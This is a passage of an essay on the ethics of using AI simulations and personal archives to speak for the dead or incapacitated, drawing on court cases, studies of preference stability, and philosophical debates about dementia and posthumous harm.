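*'Digital resurrection' leaves legal, moral questions to the living* (O'Grady, 2026) describes a Harvard discussion at which Wales later explained how she had written the script. She was angry and wanted the longest sentence the law allowed, but she tried to keep those feelings out of the script and left out anything she wasn't absolutely sure her brother would say. The avatar neither forgave Horcasitas nor asked for a particular sentence, because she didn't know whether Pelkey would have done either. This is what a surrogate is supposed to do under substituted judgment, and Wales seems to have taken more care over it than many surrogates do.

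Listeners may have heard more in the video than Wales wrote. The family's lawyer, Jessica Gattuso, called it "a message of forgiveness" and expected it to affect everyone, including the shooter. Pelkey's brother John said that hearing the avatar talk about forgiveness was healing, "because that was the man that I knew". He recognized his brother's character, which is good evidence that Wales had described it well. But Pelkey never had the chance to form an opinion about the man who killed him, so no archive could have contained one, and Wales had to infer it. If she had told the judge in her own voice that her brother was a forgiving man, the judge could have asked her for examples, as Mr Justice Hayden could with Mrs P's daughters. The avatar could not answer such questions. At the Harvard discussion, the classicist Kathleen Coleman objected to scripting the dead at all, however confident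 the writer is, because "nobody is ever completely predictable".

The judge said he "loved that AI" and sentenced Horcasitas to ten and a half years, a year more than prosecutors had recommended. Horcasitas's lawyer filed notice of an appeal within hours. The lawyer called the video "inauthentic" in a FOX 10 Phoenix report, *Chris Pelkey's AI-generated victim impact statement draws criticism*. On appeal, the state and the family argued that the video was clearly credited to Wales and was no different from any other video shown at a sentencing, according to Mealey's *Admissibility Of AI Video Of Homicide Victim At Issue In Arizona Appeal* (2026).

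In September 2026 a three-judge panel of the Arizona Court of Appeals overturned the sentence but upheld the manslaughter conviction. O'Grady reports that the panel found the trial court had committed a "fundamental error" by allowing the video and relying on it, despite the avatar's opening disclosure and the credit to Wales. The judge had also heard from many relatives and friends, so nobody can say how much the video influenced him. But if it did lead him to a longer sentence, the sight of Pelkey alive must have influenced him more than the forgiving words.

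### The interview with Joaquin Oliver

In August 2025 the journalist Jim Acosta interviewed a simulation of Joaquin Oliver, who died in the 2018 school shooting in Parkland, Florida. According to Spitale and Germani, Oliver's parents had created it as part of their campaign for gun control, and had at first used it privately to hear their son's voice again. Morris and Brubaker describe a similar appeal from early 2024, in which activists recreated the voices of gun violence victims to plead with American legislators.

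Who wrote the words is less clear than in Pelkey's case. Spitale and Germani attribute the simulation to the parents but don't say whether the parents scripted its answers or a language model generated them. If the parents wrote the answers, they are responsible for each one, as Wales is for her script. If a model generated them, the parents chose the material and the instructions, but no person chose the words, some of which may have come from what campaigners or teenagers in general tend to say. Viewers would need to know which it was before deciding how much the interview revealed about Oliver.

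Oliver's parents may well be right about what he would have wanted. They knew him, and he could plausibly have supported their campaign if he had survived the school shooting. But his records stop before the shooting, so they can't contain his views on how the country should respond to it. If he had written about guns, his parents could publish those posts with their dates and argue from them in their own names. An interviewer can ask a simulation a follow-up question, but the reply is only more output from the same system. Only people who knew Oliver could tell Acosta what he had said or done that made them think he would agree with the campaign.

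## When the person has changed

Joaquin Oliver was 17 when his records stopped, and he would have been 25 when Acosta interviewed the simulation. Few people hold all the same opinions at those two ages. Any archive ends before the decision it is used for, often by years, and the person may have changed in between. Researchers have measured how much people change, but whether earlier wishes should still govern someone who no longer holds them is a moral question, which philosophers have debated mostly through cases of dementia.

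### How long treatment wishes last

*Stability of End-of-Life Preferences* (Auriemma, Nadiger and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 59 studies that had asked the same people about end-of-life care more than once. Only 24 gave enough data to calculate how stable the preferences were, and in 17 of those, more than 70 per cent of preferences stayed the same. Refusals of treatment generally lasted better than requests for it, so an old email refusing life support is probably a better guide than an equally old one asking for all possible treatment. Seriously ill patients also changed their minds less than older adults without a serious illness. Archives may therefore be a less reliable guide, because people write most of what they leave behind while they are well.

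*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* (Prince, Wilkinson and colleagues, 2026) cites this review as evidence that about 30 per cent of patients change their preferences. The review doesn't support that figure. In most of the studies, more than 70 per cent of patients kept their preferences, but 70 per cent is not an average, and Auriemma and colleagues thought the studies were too different to average.

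Murali, Poco and Malhotra (2025), in *Instability in End-of-Life Goals and Preferences of Patients Who Are Seriously Ill*, reached a more pessimistic conclusion from 25 newer studies of 5,711 patients. In ten of the studies, at least half the patients changed their goals or preferences. Among the better studies, the share of patients who changed was about seven percentage points higher for each extra round of questions.

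Part of that pattern arises because Murali and colleagues counted a patient as unstable after a single change, even if she later returned to her first answer. If each patient has a 15 per cent chance of switching each time a researcher asks again, 15 per cent will have switched at least once after one repeat and 62 per cent after six (1 − 0.85⁶), although nobody has become more changeable. But the changes were not all random, since they were associated with hopelessness, depression, a recent stay in hospital and misunderstandings about the prognosis. An email about dying may therefore reflect how its author felt that month.

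Murali and colleagues also found that broad goals, such as living longer or staying comfortable, were no more stable than wishes about particular treatments. A system is therefore less likely to avoid the problem by inferring general aims instead of specific choices. However, goals of care are narrower than values such as independence or family, which researchers have followed for much longer.

### How long values last

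Leijen, van Herk and Bardi (2022), in *Individual and generational value change in an adult population*, followed 1,599 Dutch people from 2008 to 2020. They measured all of Schwartz's ten values except tradition, and compared how each person ranked them at the start and at the end. The average correlation between the two rankings was 0.61. It was highest for baby-boomers, at 0.64, and lowest for millennials, at 0.48. For a quarter of the participants it was below 0.47, so some people's priorities shifted a good deal.

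The same study suggests that careless or uncertain answers explain much of the apparent change. For each value, Leijen and colleagues also checked whether the people who rated it highest in one survey still did so in a later one. The average correlation was 0.53 between the first two surveys, a year apart, and 0.44 over the full twelve years. If noise alone kept the one-year correlation below 1, the underlying twelve-year correlation is roughly 0.44/0.53, or 0.83. This estimate is slightly high, because some people really do change within a year, but it still suggests that values are much steadier than the raw correlations suggest.

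*Are values stable throughout adulthood?* (Smallenbroek, Stanciu and colleagues, 2023) used two German surveys. One followed 1,209 peace activists and sympathizers for 18 years, and the other covered 19,566 people from the general population over 26 years. Values of every kind kept changing up to age 40. As people got older, they cared more about others and about order and tradition, and less about success and power.

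The age of an archive matters less than how old its author was when they wrote it. Email a woman wrote at sixty is probably a fair guide to her broad priorities at seventy, but email someone wrote at twenty-two is a much worse guide to what they care about at thirty-two. Neither is a good guide to decisions about a particular treatment, since someone can keep the same values and still change her mind about a feeding tube after watching a friend live with one.

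Evidence usually becomes weaker as it ages, but not worthless. In the earlier invented example, a serious email raised the probability that the woman would refuse the tube from 60 to 86 per cent. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that she has reconsidered since, and that if she has, she is as likely to refuse as anyone else. The probability that she would refuse is then 0.7 × 86 + 0.3 × 60, or about 78 per cent.

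### People expect to stay as they are

If an archive contains its author's promise never to think differently, that promise is weak evidence that their values have stayed the same. In *The End of History Illusion*, Quoidbach, Gilbert and Wilson (2013) asked 2,717 adults how important each of Schwartz's ten values was to them. Half then answered as they would have ten years earlier, and half as they expected to in ten years' time. They compared, for example, the change that 30-year-olds predicted with the change that 40-year-olds remembered over the same decade of life. People predicted less change than those ten years older reported. The gap narrowed with age but remained among people over fifty.

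Jarrett (2013), in *The "end of history illusion" illusion*, complained that the study relied on people's memories of their past selves, which might exaggerate how much they had changed. Quoidbach and colleagues could partly check this, but only for personality, not values. In a separate survey that tested people twice, about ten years apart, the agreement between the two results was 0.52, where 1 means no change. In their own study, the agreement was 0.51 between remembered and present personality, and 0.65 between predicted and present personality. The match between 0.52 and 0.51 may be partly luck, because the survey used different people and a different questionnaire, but it suggests that people's predictions were more mistaken than their memories.

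In a smaller experiment, people said they would pay an average of $129 to see their current favourite band play in ten years. Others said they would pay an average of only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years earlier play that week. When someone writes "I will always feel this way", they are expressing how strongly they feel, which is perhaps weak evidence of how long the feeling will last.

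### Margo

The philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case of a real patient called Margo in the best-known defence of following a person's earlier wishes. Andrew Firlik, a medical student, met her when she had Alzheimer's disease. She listened to the same songs over and over and didn't remember her carers' names, but she enjoyed reading and painting, and Firlik thought her one of the happiest people he had known. Dworkin asked readers to imagine that years earlier, while competent, she had signed a document refusing treatment for any other serious illness if she developed Alzheimer's. Suppose she now catches pneumonia, which antibiotics would cure.

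Dworkin thought her doctors should let her die. He distinguished experiential interests, in enjoying things and avoiding pain, from critical interests, in living the kind of life one thinks good. People regularly give up pleasure for a friendship or a project, so they treat critical interests as more important. A critical interest can also be satisfied without the person feeling it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a sailor who cared about his wooden boat. It makes sense to preserve the boat for his sake even after he has died, whereas nobody can satisfy a childhood wish to play with dolls once the child has grown up.

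Margo can no longer judge her life as a whole, so in Dworkin's view she cannot form new critical interests or give up her old ones. Her document is therefore the last statement of those interests. He reached the same answer from autonomy, which he valued because it lets people live in accordance with their own character. If Margo has lost that capacity, respecting it means following the decisions she made while she had it. This is precedent autonomy, the claimed right of a competent person to make binding decisions about how they will be treated if they become incompetent.

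Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, objected that a decision about antibiotics can affect only Margo's present and future. If Margo's earlier hopes for her life have failed, that is sad, but withholding antibiotics won't undo it. Dresser wants doctors to judge what is good for the patient as she is now. According to *Advance directives as a tool to respect patients’ values and preferences*, she thinks it makes no sense to say that dignity or privacy affects the well-being of people too impaired to understand either, and that honouring their past wishes could seriously harm them.

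They disagree about whether something can be bad for Margo when she can no longer mind it. The example of the sailor's boat supports Dworkin on that point, but it gives less support to his conclusion, because the sailor is dead and has no present interest in having the boat sold, while Margo is alive and enjoying herself. One can accept that her earlier wishes matter and still doubt that they outweigh all the pleasant days she has left.

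Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia leaves a different person in the same body, who is no more bound by Margo's document than a stranger would be. Wijsbek and Nys (2022), in *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia*, reply that a new human being would then, oddly, come into existence whenever dementia became severe enough. When Margo's family says that she has changed, they are still talking about the same person. The philosopher Jeff McMahan accepted that she is the same individual but argued that her reasons to care about her earlier or later self weaken as the psychological links between them do. Even so, he sided with the earlier self, partly because he thought a severely demented patient has no strong interest in staying alive, which anyone who has met a patient like Margo may find hard to believe.

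### Patients who still value things

In *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, Jaworska argues against the assumption that patients such as Margo have no critical interests of their own. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, having convictions and acting on them in a complicated world, and dementia can destroy the second long before the first. She describes a patient who could not name the day of the week or find her way to the bathroom but volunteered for research because she thought she should help her "fellow man". That is a conviction about how to live, and someone else can help her act on it. Jaworska holds that patients who still value things in this way keep their authority, and that surrogates should follow their present values when these conflict with earlier ones.

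On Jaworska's view, an archive can be useful even though it has no authority over the patient's present values. If an archive showed that the woman who wanted to help her fellow man had given blood every few months for thirty years, her remark would seem less like a stock phrase and more like the expression of a value she had kept despite her memory loss. Relatives could then explain to a doctor what she probably meant. But the value would count even without a long history, and Jaworska would reject using a program to search the woman's old letters for reasons to discount what she now enjoys.

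Karin Jongsma, another ethicist, replies that losing a value is different from choosing to drop one. An athlete who can no longer run may reflect on his loss and come to care about other things. A person with dementia does not choose what to forget, so whatever she still cares about has survived by accident. Govert den Hartogh makes a similar point with the biblical story of Saul, who persecuted Christians until his conversion and then became the apostle Paul. Saul's old values no longer determine Paul's interests, because Paul revoked them. A patient with dementia has not revoked her old values, which have only "disappeared beyond the horizon".

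Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, argues that people choose very few of their values. They get them from parents, schools and chance meetings, and others respect those values anyway. He imagines Carl, who nursed a grandmother with dementia and told his doctor that he wanted no life-extending care if he ever stopped recognizing his family. Carl then loses all memory of his grandmother in a car crash. When he is reminded of his instructions, he says they no longer matter to him. Sergeant thinks the doctor should obviously listen to him, even though Carl did not choose to forget.

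The example shows that an unchosen change can have authority. But it is convincing because Carl is competent when his doctor reminds him of the old instruction, so he can consider it and reject it, which Margo can't do. Sergeant then describes a version in which Carl has Alzheimer's and says he has learned to enjoy the experiences he has left. Jongsma and den Hartogh dispute whether a remark like that amounts to reconsidering. The more clearly a patient can express such a view, the harder it is to dismiss, which suggests that authority fades gradually rather than ending when a doctor finds her incompetent.

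### The Dutch euthanasia case

The conflict reached a criminal court in the Netherlands in the case of a patient whom Wijsbek and Nys call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in a nursing home with dementia, and two of her brothers had died of Alzheimer's. When she was diagnosed with Alzheimer's in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia when she was "no longer able to remain at home with my husband". She also signed a printed clause accepting that a doctor might act on a request "about which I might have changed my mind had I been fully conscious".

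In March 2016 Mrs Cornel entered a nursing home against her will. A former teacher, she gave the other residents tasks, and hit and bit the staff who intervened. At night she banged on doors looking for her husband. She told the nurses about twenty times a day that she wanted to die. Marinou Arends, a geriatrician at the home, asked three times whether she should help her die, but Mrs Cornel never said yes. She looked bewildered and said that would be going too far.

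After a month of observation, Arends consulted two independent doctors, the staff and the family, who all agreed that Mrs Cornel was suffering unbearably and that the conditions in her directive had been met. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her why. As Arends injected the drugs, Mrs Cornel half rose, and her son-in-law laid her back down. Prosecutors charged Arends with ending a life on request and, alternatively, with murder. A district court acquitted her in 2019.

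The Dutch Supreme Court (2020) upheld the acquittal. It held that a doctor may follow a written euthanasia request from a patient with advanced dementia if the request specifically covers that situation and the patient is suffering unbearably with no prospect of improvement. Doctors should interpret the request from its wording and from other circumstances that reveal what the patient intended. They may have to refuse if the patient's behaviour or words show that her condition does not match the one she wrote about. DutchNews.nl (2020) reports that the court also removed a written reprimand from Arends, and that euthanasia review committees afterwards told doctors they had room for interpretation.

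Interpretation mattered in this case because Mrs Cornel had revised her directive in 2015 to ask for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". According to Wijsbek and Nys, she probably added this wording because her geriatrician had told her that the Dutch medical association then required patients to confirm their request at the time of euthanasia. Someone comparing the two documents might instead conclude that she had changed her mind and wanted to make the final decision herself. Software that detected the new wording could easily have misinterpreted her reason for adding it.

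The judgment leaves open who is right about Margo. As Wijsbek and Nys observe, Mrs Cornel was miserable, so her earlier wishes and her present well-being both favoured euthanasia. A contented patient would not meet the requirement of unbearable suffering, whatever she had written. But that requirement applies only to euthanasia, not to refusing a feeding tube or antibiotics. Wijsbek and Nys think this difference is important because nobody has a right to have a doctor kill them, while treating people against their will violates their autonomy. They admit that a doctor would still face a painful dilemma if a patient with a euthanasia directive seemed contented.

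### Changing while still competent

Most people whose values change can say so. Their earlier records matter when a system answers for them without asking them, or when they later lose capacity and leave an archive that covers several phases of their life.

The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster, but who no longer wants to when the day comes. Almost nobody thinks he should go, or that skipping the ride makes his life slightly worse. Heathwood discusses a version in which a man has wanted rock and roll at his fiftieth birthday party all his life, but comes to prefer easy listening a week beforehand. If each year of wanting counted equally, the party should have rock and roll. Brandt once thought that a person's good consists in getting what they want, but he gave up the idea because he could find no satisfactory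 way to handle desires that change.

One possible reply is that some desires apply only as long as the person still has them. Parfit (1984), in *Reasons and Persons*, points out that someone may want to swim when the moon rises, but only if he still wants to swim then. The man's taste in music is probably like that. But Parfit also describes wanting, when young, to be a poet, whether or not he would go on wanting it. He lost the desire, and it seems to give him no reason to write poems now. So even a sincere, unconditional desire can stop giving a person reasons to act once he no longer has it.

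Parfit's hardest case concerns a young Russian nobleman who will inherit large estates. He is a socialist and plans to give the land to the peasants, but he suspects his ideals will fade. He signs a document giving the land away, which he can revoke only with his wife's consent, and makes her promise to refuse if he ever asks. When he asks for her consent in middle age, she may well feel that she owes her loyalty to the young man she made the promise to, and that the older man cannot release her from it.

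The nobleman's early letters would be excellent evidence of what he wanted, including what he wanted to happen if he changed, but they would not make him incompetent at fifty. If he then had a stroke and a hospital had to choose his treatment, most people would start from the views he held just before it, whatever his younger self thought of them. Den Hartogh's distinction explains why, since the nobleman, unlike Margo, had revoked his ideals.

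### Weighing past, present and future selves

Starting from the latest view gives the past no weight, which some people find too harsh. In *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, Pettigrew suggests that a person facing a life-changing decision should think of themselves as a collective of past, present and future selves with different values. Each self scores the options, each score gets a weight, and the person picks the option with the highest weighted average.

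Suppose Ruth, who is 45, must decide whether to keep her parents' farm. At 25 she loved it. Now she would rather sell it and move, though she expects to feel more attached to it when she is old. The scores and weights in this example are invented.

| | Weight | Keep the farm | Sell it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth at 25 | 0.2 | 9 | 2 |
| Ruth now | 0.5 | 4 | 7 |
| Ruth at 65, as she expects to be | 0.3 | 6 | 5 |
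| Weighted average | | 5.6 | 5.4 |

Keeping the farm wins narrowly, although Ruth would now rather sell. If she moves a tenth of the weight from her younger self to her present one, selling wins by 5.9 to 5.1. The method makes her choice of weights explicit, but she still has to defend it. The scores also have to be on a common scale. If Ruth at 25 gave everything a 9 or a 2, her younger self will have more influence than its weight should give it.

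A model trained on someone's whole archive can give some of that person's selves more weight than others without anyone intending it. Suppose Ruth kept a diary of 300,000 words in her twenties and has since written only 100,000 words of email. A model fine-tuned on all of it without dates would learn from three times as much text by the young woman who loved the farm, and would tend to answer as she would have. This hidden weighting would reflect how much Ruth wrote at each age, whereas Pettigrew's weights are supposed to reflect what each self is owed.

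### Guessing how the person would have developed

A more ambitious system would try to work out what the person would think today, which substituted judgment can seem to require. In 2007, Linus Broström, Mats Johansson and Morten Klemme Nielsen pointed out that "what the patient would have decided" is an incomplete instruction. It doesn't specify how competent the imagined patient is, what she knows, what she cares about or what circumstances she is deciding in.

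Whether Margo would accept the antibiotics if she were competent may depend on which competent Margo one imagines. She could be as she was before the disease, watching a film of her present life. She could become lucid for an hour, remembering how pleasant the past year had been and knowing that she would soon slip back. Or she could regain her reasoning but keep her present tastes. The first Margo might refuse the antibiotics and the third accept them. More data would not settle which of them a system should simulate. If its archive stops before the illness, the system will probably default to something like the first, and its users may not realize that there were other options.

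Projecting a person's values forward also requires evidence about how people develop, and the available evidence is mostly averages. A system could take a woman's profile at thirty and add the average shift towards tradition and concern for others. This would predict her future values from population trends, and might be badly wrong if she left her church at forty. For older people, the adjustment would make little difference, because Leijen and colleagues found little average change among them.

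Some philosophers would improve the imagined patient as well as update her. They hold that what is good for a person is what she would want for herself if she knew all the relevant facts and reasoned well. Limited correction of this kind is sensible, as when a surrogate allows for a patient's mistaken beliefs about resuscitation. But Connie Rosati objected in 1995 that a fully informed version of someone might be so different from her that she would have no reason to accept its advice. A woman who knew firsthand what every illness and every kind of life was like might be calm about death in a way the actual woman would find chilling. The more a system idealizes her, the less her own records can confirm its reports.

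Krister Bykvist argues in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences* that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are living it, not on how you would have felt about it if you had never lived it. If he is right, a system that predicted what Margo would think if she had stayed well would not show how good her present life is for her, because it would be predicting the attitude of someone leading a different life. Dworkin could accept this and still say that her document should be obeyed as an exercise of autonomy.

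Projection looks most tempting for people who would probably adapt. Many people dread life in a wheelchair but change their minds once they are in one. Emily Walsh has argued that dementia may change people's preferences in a similar way, but Wijsbek and Nys reply that a person with severe dementia no longer has the capacities needed to reassess and revise their preferences. Later approval also may not prove that a decision was right. Pettigrew discusses Laurie Paul and Cass Sunstein's worry that people may endorse a nudge afterwards only because it changed their values. Similarly, a patient who comes to accept her condition may have discovered that it is tolerable, or her values may have changed.

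If a patient is likely to wake up able to decide, the doctors usually don't need to guess. Suppose a man is sedated after an accident that will leave him in a wheelchair. His earlier views about living that way may have been mistaken, and any model of him may be wrong too. The doctors can keep him alive and ask him once he has experienced that life. If they instead withheld treatment because of a mistaken prediction that he would refuse it, he would lose the chance to disagree.

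### Reading a dated archive

When nobody can ask the person, dates help a reader to distinguish a change of mind from a mixture of opinions. Suppose the woman with the brain haemorrhage wrote in 2004 that only God could end a life, and in 2016 that she had stopped believing this and wished the doctors had let her husband die sooner. The later email rejects the earlier view and gives a reason, so there is no reason to average the two. Two conflicting messages from the same month would need a different explanation, such as Alice's fear of her family's judgement. It therefore helps to compare what someone wrote to the same people at different times.

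A long silence is harder to interpret. If the woman never mentioned the subject again after 2004, she might have kept her belief until her haemorrhage or lost it gradually without telling anyone. People announce conversions more often than they announce that something has stopped mattering to them. A system should give the date of the last relevant statement with its answer, and should express less confidence if the person was young when they made it or has since been through a bereavement, a divorce or a serious illness.

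Dating the records cannot show her children whether a belief she held until she became ill should outweigh what she enjoys now, but the archive may contain her own opinion on that question, which is worth looking for. Mrs Cornel signed a clause about changing her mind. Margo could have written that she wanted no antibiotics even if she seemed happy, or that her family should ignore the document if she seemed happy. Dworkin and Dresser would both accept the second instruction. The first would make Margo's earlier wishes clear, but Dresser would still say that the doctors should treat her pneumonia.

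## Whether the wishes of the dead still count

Dresser wanted doctors to treat Margo's pneumonia because Margo was alive and enjoying herself. After a death, no present well-being competes with the person's earlier wishes, which might make following an archive seem easier, but the person can also no longer gain or lose by what anyone does. It would therefore be unclear who benefited from even a perfect report of a dead woman's wishes.

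Suppose the woman with twenty years of email has died. Her will leaves her house and meadow to a wildlife charity, and a note in her desk asks her children to burn her diaries unread. Ten years later, a company offers to buy the meadow for a solar farm. She never considered this possibility, and one of the charity's trustees suggests consulting a model trained on her email.

### Nobody left to harm

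The Greek philosopher Epicurus argued that death is nothing to us. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Death* (2002) reconstructs his reasoning as follows. Only pleasant or painful experiences are good or bad for a person in themselves, and anything else is bad for her only if it brings her such experiences. Being dead brings her none, so it is not bad for her. By the same reasoning, nothing that happens afterwards is bad for her either. If her son reads the diaries after the funeral, she will feel no embarrassment, so he does her no harm.

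The philosopher Ernest Partridge also denied that anyone can harm the dead. In 1981 he wrote that "after death no events can alter a moment of a person's life". He thought that having an interest in something means being able to gain or lose by it, which the dead cannot do. But he believed it was wrong to slander them or ignore their wills, so he needed a reason that did not depend on harm to them.

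### Harm to the person who was alive

Many philosophers reject Epicurus's first step. Thomas Nagel described a man whose friends betray him and ridicule him behind his back, but treat him so politely that he never suffers for it. This still seems to be a misfortune for him. *Posthumous Harm* (Heathwood, 2025) explains why the example does not settle whether the dead can be harmed. The betrayed man exists while his friends ridicule him, but the woman no longer exists when her son opens the diary. Partridge insisted that the betrayal does not harm the man either, so long as it never affects him.

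Joel Feinberg at first answered that a person's interests outlive her and suffer the harm in her place. He later gave this up because it treated each interest as if it "were a little person in its own right", and came to agree with George Pitcher that the victim is the person who was alive. As Hauskeller (2017) explains, Pitcher thinks an event harms someone if it goes against one of their more important desires or interests, and people have desires about what happens after they die. On this view, if the son reads the diaries, he thwarts a wish his mother held for years, and she was harmed during the years when she held it.

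Although this seems to require the son to change the past, Pitcher's defenders reply that making something true is different from causing it. In Heathwood's example, Mia smokes a cigarette and announces that it is her last, but she smokes another five years later. The later cigarette does not physically affect the earlier one, but it makes it true that the earlier one was not her last. Similarly, when the son reads the diaries, he makes it true that his mother had a wish that would go unfulfilled. Feinberg held that this was true all along, although nobody could have known it while she was alive.

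Joan Callahan objected that a negligent undertaker would then be to blame long before he did anything wrong. Raymond Belliotti replied that the harm and the blame can occur at different times. Philosophy Now's *Are There Duties To The Dead* criticizes Pitcher's definition of harm because, under it, a teacher could harm a student by marking her fairly. Pitcher could accept that the teacher harms the student but deny that this wrongs her. But then showing that the son harmed his mother would not be enough to show that he wronged her.

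### Boonin's defence

David Boonin's book *Dead Wrong* (2019) defends a version of this view. It opens with the painter Clyfford Still, who wanted all his work kept together in one museum or not seen at all. He got his wish about thirty years after he died. Boonin thinks this was good for Still, and that selling off the roughly 2,400 pieces would have harmed him.

In *David Boonin*, Timmerman (2022) describes Boonin's argument that acts after a person's death can harm that person. Suppose Carol cheats on Bob, who never finds out and never feels any effect. Boonin claims that she harms him, and that the best explanation is that she frustrates his desire for her to be faithful. People also have desires about what happens after their deaths, and later acts can frustrate those too. Boonin counts only desires relevant to the person's own life, which excludes a passing wish for a sick stranger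 to recover. Some critics suspect that the argument requires backward causation. Boonin replies that Carol harms Bob instantly, however far away he is, and that no physical cause works like that either.

Timmerman suspects that this last reply may be a better argument against basing harm on desires than for the possibility of harm after death. He also thinks the whole case will persuade mainly people who already share Boonin's intuition about Bob. Chan (2023), in *David Boonin, Dead Wrong*, is more optimistic, because people can reach similar conclusions in other ways. For example, someone who thinks Carol acts wrongly because she breaks a promise can say the same about breaking a promise to a dying parent.

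Even if the harm is real, it is in the past, and people often disregard past harms. Heathwood borrows a case from Parfit in which a patient wakes up in hospital unsure whether he had ten hours of painful surgery yesterday or will have one hour of it tomorrow. Either way, he will not remember it. He should hope for the ten hours, despite the greater pain, because they would already be over. If that attitude extends to thwarted wishes, the woman's children could admit that reading her diaries harms her and still see no reason to stop.

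Heathwood doubts that it extends that far. It may be reasonable for the patient himself but not for other people, and it is less obviously reasonable about desires than about pain. The son's position also differs from the patient's, because the son himself is deciding whether to thwart the wish.

### Honouring the dead for the sake of the living

Partridge himself thought we should respect the dead because the living benefit from the practice. People want to provide for causes and families that will outlast them, and they can do so with confidence only if survivors generally keep their word. His example was Alfred Nobel. If Nobel's relatives had overturned his will because he could no longer be harmed, they would have weakened everyone's trust in wills, including their own. If earlier generations had behaved that way, Nobel might never have endowed his prizes.

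Lam (2019), in *The Invisible Hand from the Grave*, also appeals to the living but reaches a much harsher conclusion. He imagines a man whose dying wish is for someone to publish his book on a homeopathic cure for pneumonia. His survivors think the book is dangerous but publish it out of respect, and hundreds of readers die because they do not seek standard treatment. Lam argues that if survivors can harm a dead man by making his work pointless, they can harm him at least as much by letting it do damage. They therefore have to judge for themselves which course is better. Once they have done that, in his view, the dead man's wish gives them no further reason to carry it out.

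The example shows that other people's lives can outweigh a dead man's wish, but it doesn't show that the wish has no weight. If burial and cremation would suit the living equally well, it seems reasonable to choose whichever the dead person asked for.

### The house, the diaries and the solar farm

Most of these views support giving the house and meadow to the charity. Pitcher and Boonin would do so because the woman wanted the charity to have them, and Partridge because people need to be able to rely on wills. An Epicurean could support enforcing her will for Partridge's reason. Lam, however, denies that property rights survive death and would decide who gets the house based on the needs of the living.

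The others would move closer to Lam's view if honoring the woman's wishes placed a heavy burden on the living. Chan complains that Boonin says too little about such conflicts. In the late 1700s, for example, the cemeteries of Paris were overflowing. Moving the bones to the Catacombs helped the living, though the dead would probably have objected. Boonin suggests comparing the strength of the desires on each side. An archive could help, because twenty years of email might show whether the woman cared deeply about the meadow or mentioned it once.

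The views differ more sharply over the diaries. If the son reads them in secret and then burns them, nobody finds out, so nobody loses trust in such requests, and Partridge's argument gives him little direct reason not to read them. Lam would probably see nothing wrong if no living person had a stake. For Pitcher and Boonin, the secrecy makes no difference. The disagreement matters for AI because software can process a private archive without any person reading it or any relative knowing.

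The woman may also have had no wish about some uses of her records. If she wrote her note before chatbots existed, she cannot have wanted her children to keep her diaries out of one, though she may have had a broader wish for privacy that covers it. Barbara Baum Levenbook holds that being degraded is bad for a person whether or not they mind, and that this can happen after death. On her view, a griefbot that made the woman ridiculous could harm her even if she had never imagined such a thing.

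American law protects the decisions of the dead more than their privacy or reputation. Smolensky notes that most wills, burial requests and organ donations stand even when the living would prefer otherwise. But an executor cannot sue someone for libelling the dead person, and relatives can often obtain the person's sensitive medical information.

The solar farm is the hardest case for anyone who wants to use a model to represent the dead. The woman had no wish about it, so the trustees cannot frustrate her wishes about it by selling the meadow. If the model predicts that she would have refused, it is predicting a wish she might have formed, and Pitcher's account protects only wishes that people really had. Some wishes she did have may still bear on the sale. For instance, she may have wanted skylarks to keep nesting in the meadow, and the model could find the emails where she wrote about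 them.

If she also wanted the charity to do whatever she would have chosen, ignoring an accurate prediction would thwart that wish. But many people would hate the idea of trustees consulting an imitation of them about planning applications, so nobody should assume this wish without evidence. Partridge's argument gives predictions little support at present, because few people arrange their affairs expecting survivors to follow a model's predictions. The theory of harm most generous to the dead therefore gives a system little authority over new questions unless the person asked for it. Her children might still want to know what she would have thought, because they loved her.

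### A will and a system that keeps answering

A will contains a limited number of instructions, and the woman could read them all and cross out any she disliked before she signed. Her executor is finished after distributing the property. But a model can keep producing new "wishes" for as long as someone runs it, and she will have approved none of them.

Errors also accumulate. Suppose each answer has an 80 per cent chance of matching what she would have said, and the mistakes are independent. The chance that ten answers are all correct is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 per cent. If the trustees act on each answer before asking the next question, they could soon be running a charity she would not recognize while believing they are following her instructions.

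Courts already do something similar on a small scale under a doctrine called cy-près. When a charitable gift's original purpose becomes illegal or conflicts with public policy, the charity must spend the money in the lawful way closest to the donor's wishes. Lam's example is a school that the chocolate manufacturer Milton Hershey endowed for poor white male orphans, which can no longer exclude other children because of their race. People extend a dead donor's purpose in this way only because the written instructions have failed, whereas a model could do so at any time.

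The law gives the dead less power to make continuing decisions. Lam notes that a founder cannot require her business to keep manufacturing in her home town after her death, because markets change and her instructions might ruin it. He also imagines a law that lets people leave a "perpetual vote" in their wills, which the state would count in every election. He thinks almost everyone would reject this, because the dead do not live with the results and cannot learn anything new. A model that chose candidates for them would be even harder to justify, because the voter would not even have chosen the party.

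### Old objections to rule by the dead

In *Letter from Thomas Jefferson to James Madison (1789)*, Jefferson argued that "the earth belongs in usufruct to the living", meaning that they may use it and take what it produces but do not own it outright. He reasoned that if one generation could burden the land with debts for ever, the land would in effect belong to the dead. From a table of deaths, he calculated that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in 18 years and 8 months. He rounded this up to 19 years and concluded that no public debt, law or constitution should last longer. He thought the same principle allowed the living to redirect land given permanently to churches, hospitals and colleges.

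According to the Federalist Society's *The Earth Belongs to the Living*, Madison replied that the living owe a debt for the improvements made by the dead that they benefit from. The charity may well owe the woman something for her meadow. That is a reason to respect the terms of her gift, but not every opinion a model later attributes to her.

John Stuart Mill defended the right to leave property by will, but he did not think people who set up endowments should control them for ever. In an 1833 essay, he argued that founders' directions should bind for their own lifetimes and for as long afterwards as a prudent person could be expected to foresee. Because this limit depends on what founders can know, it also suits a model's predictions of a person's wishes well, since these become less reliable as circumstances grow less like those the person wrote about.

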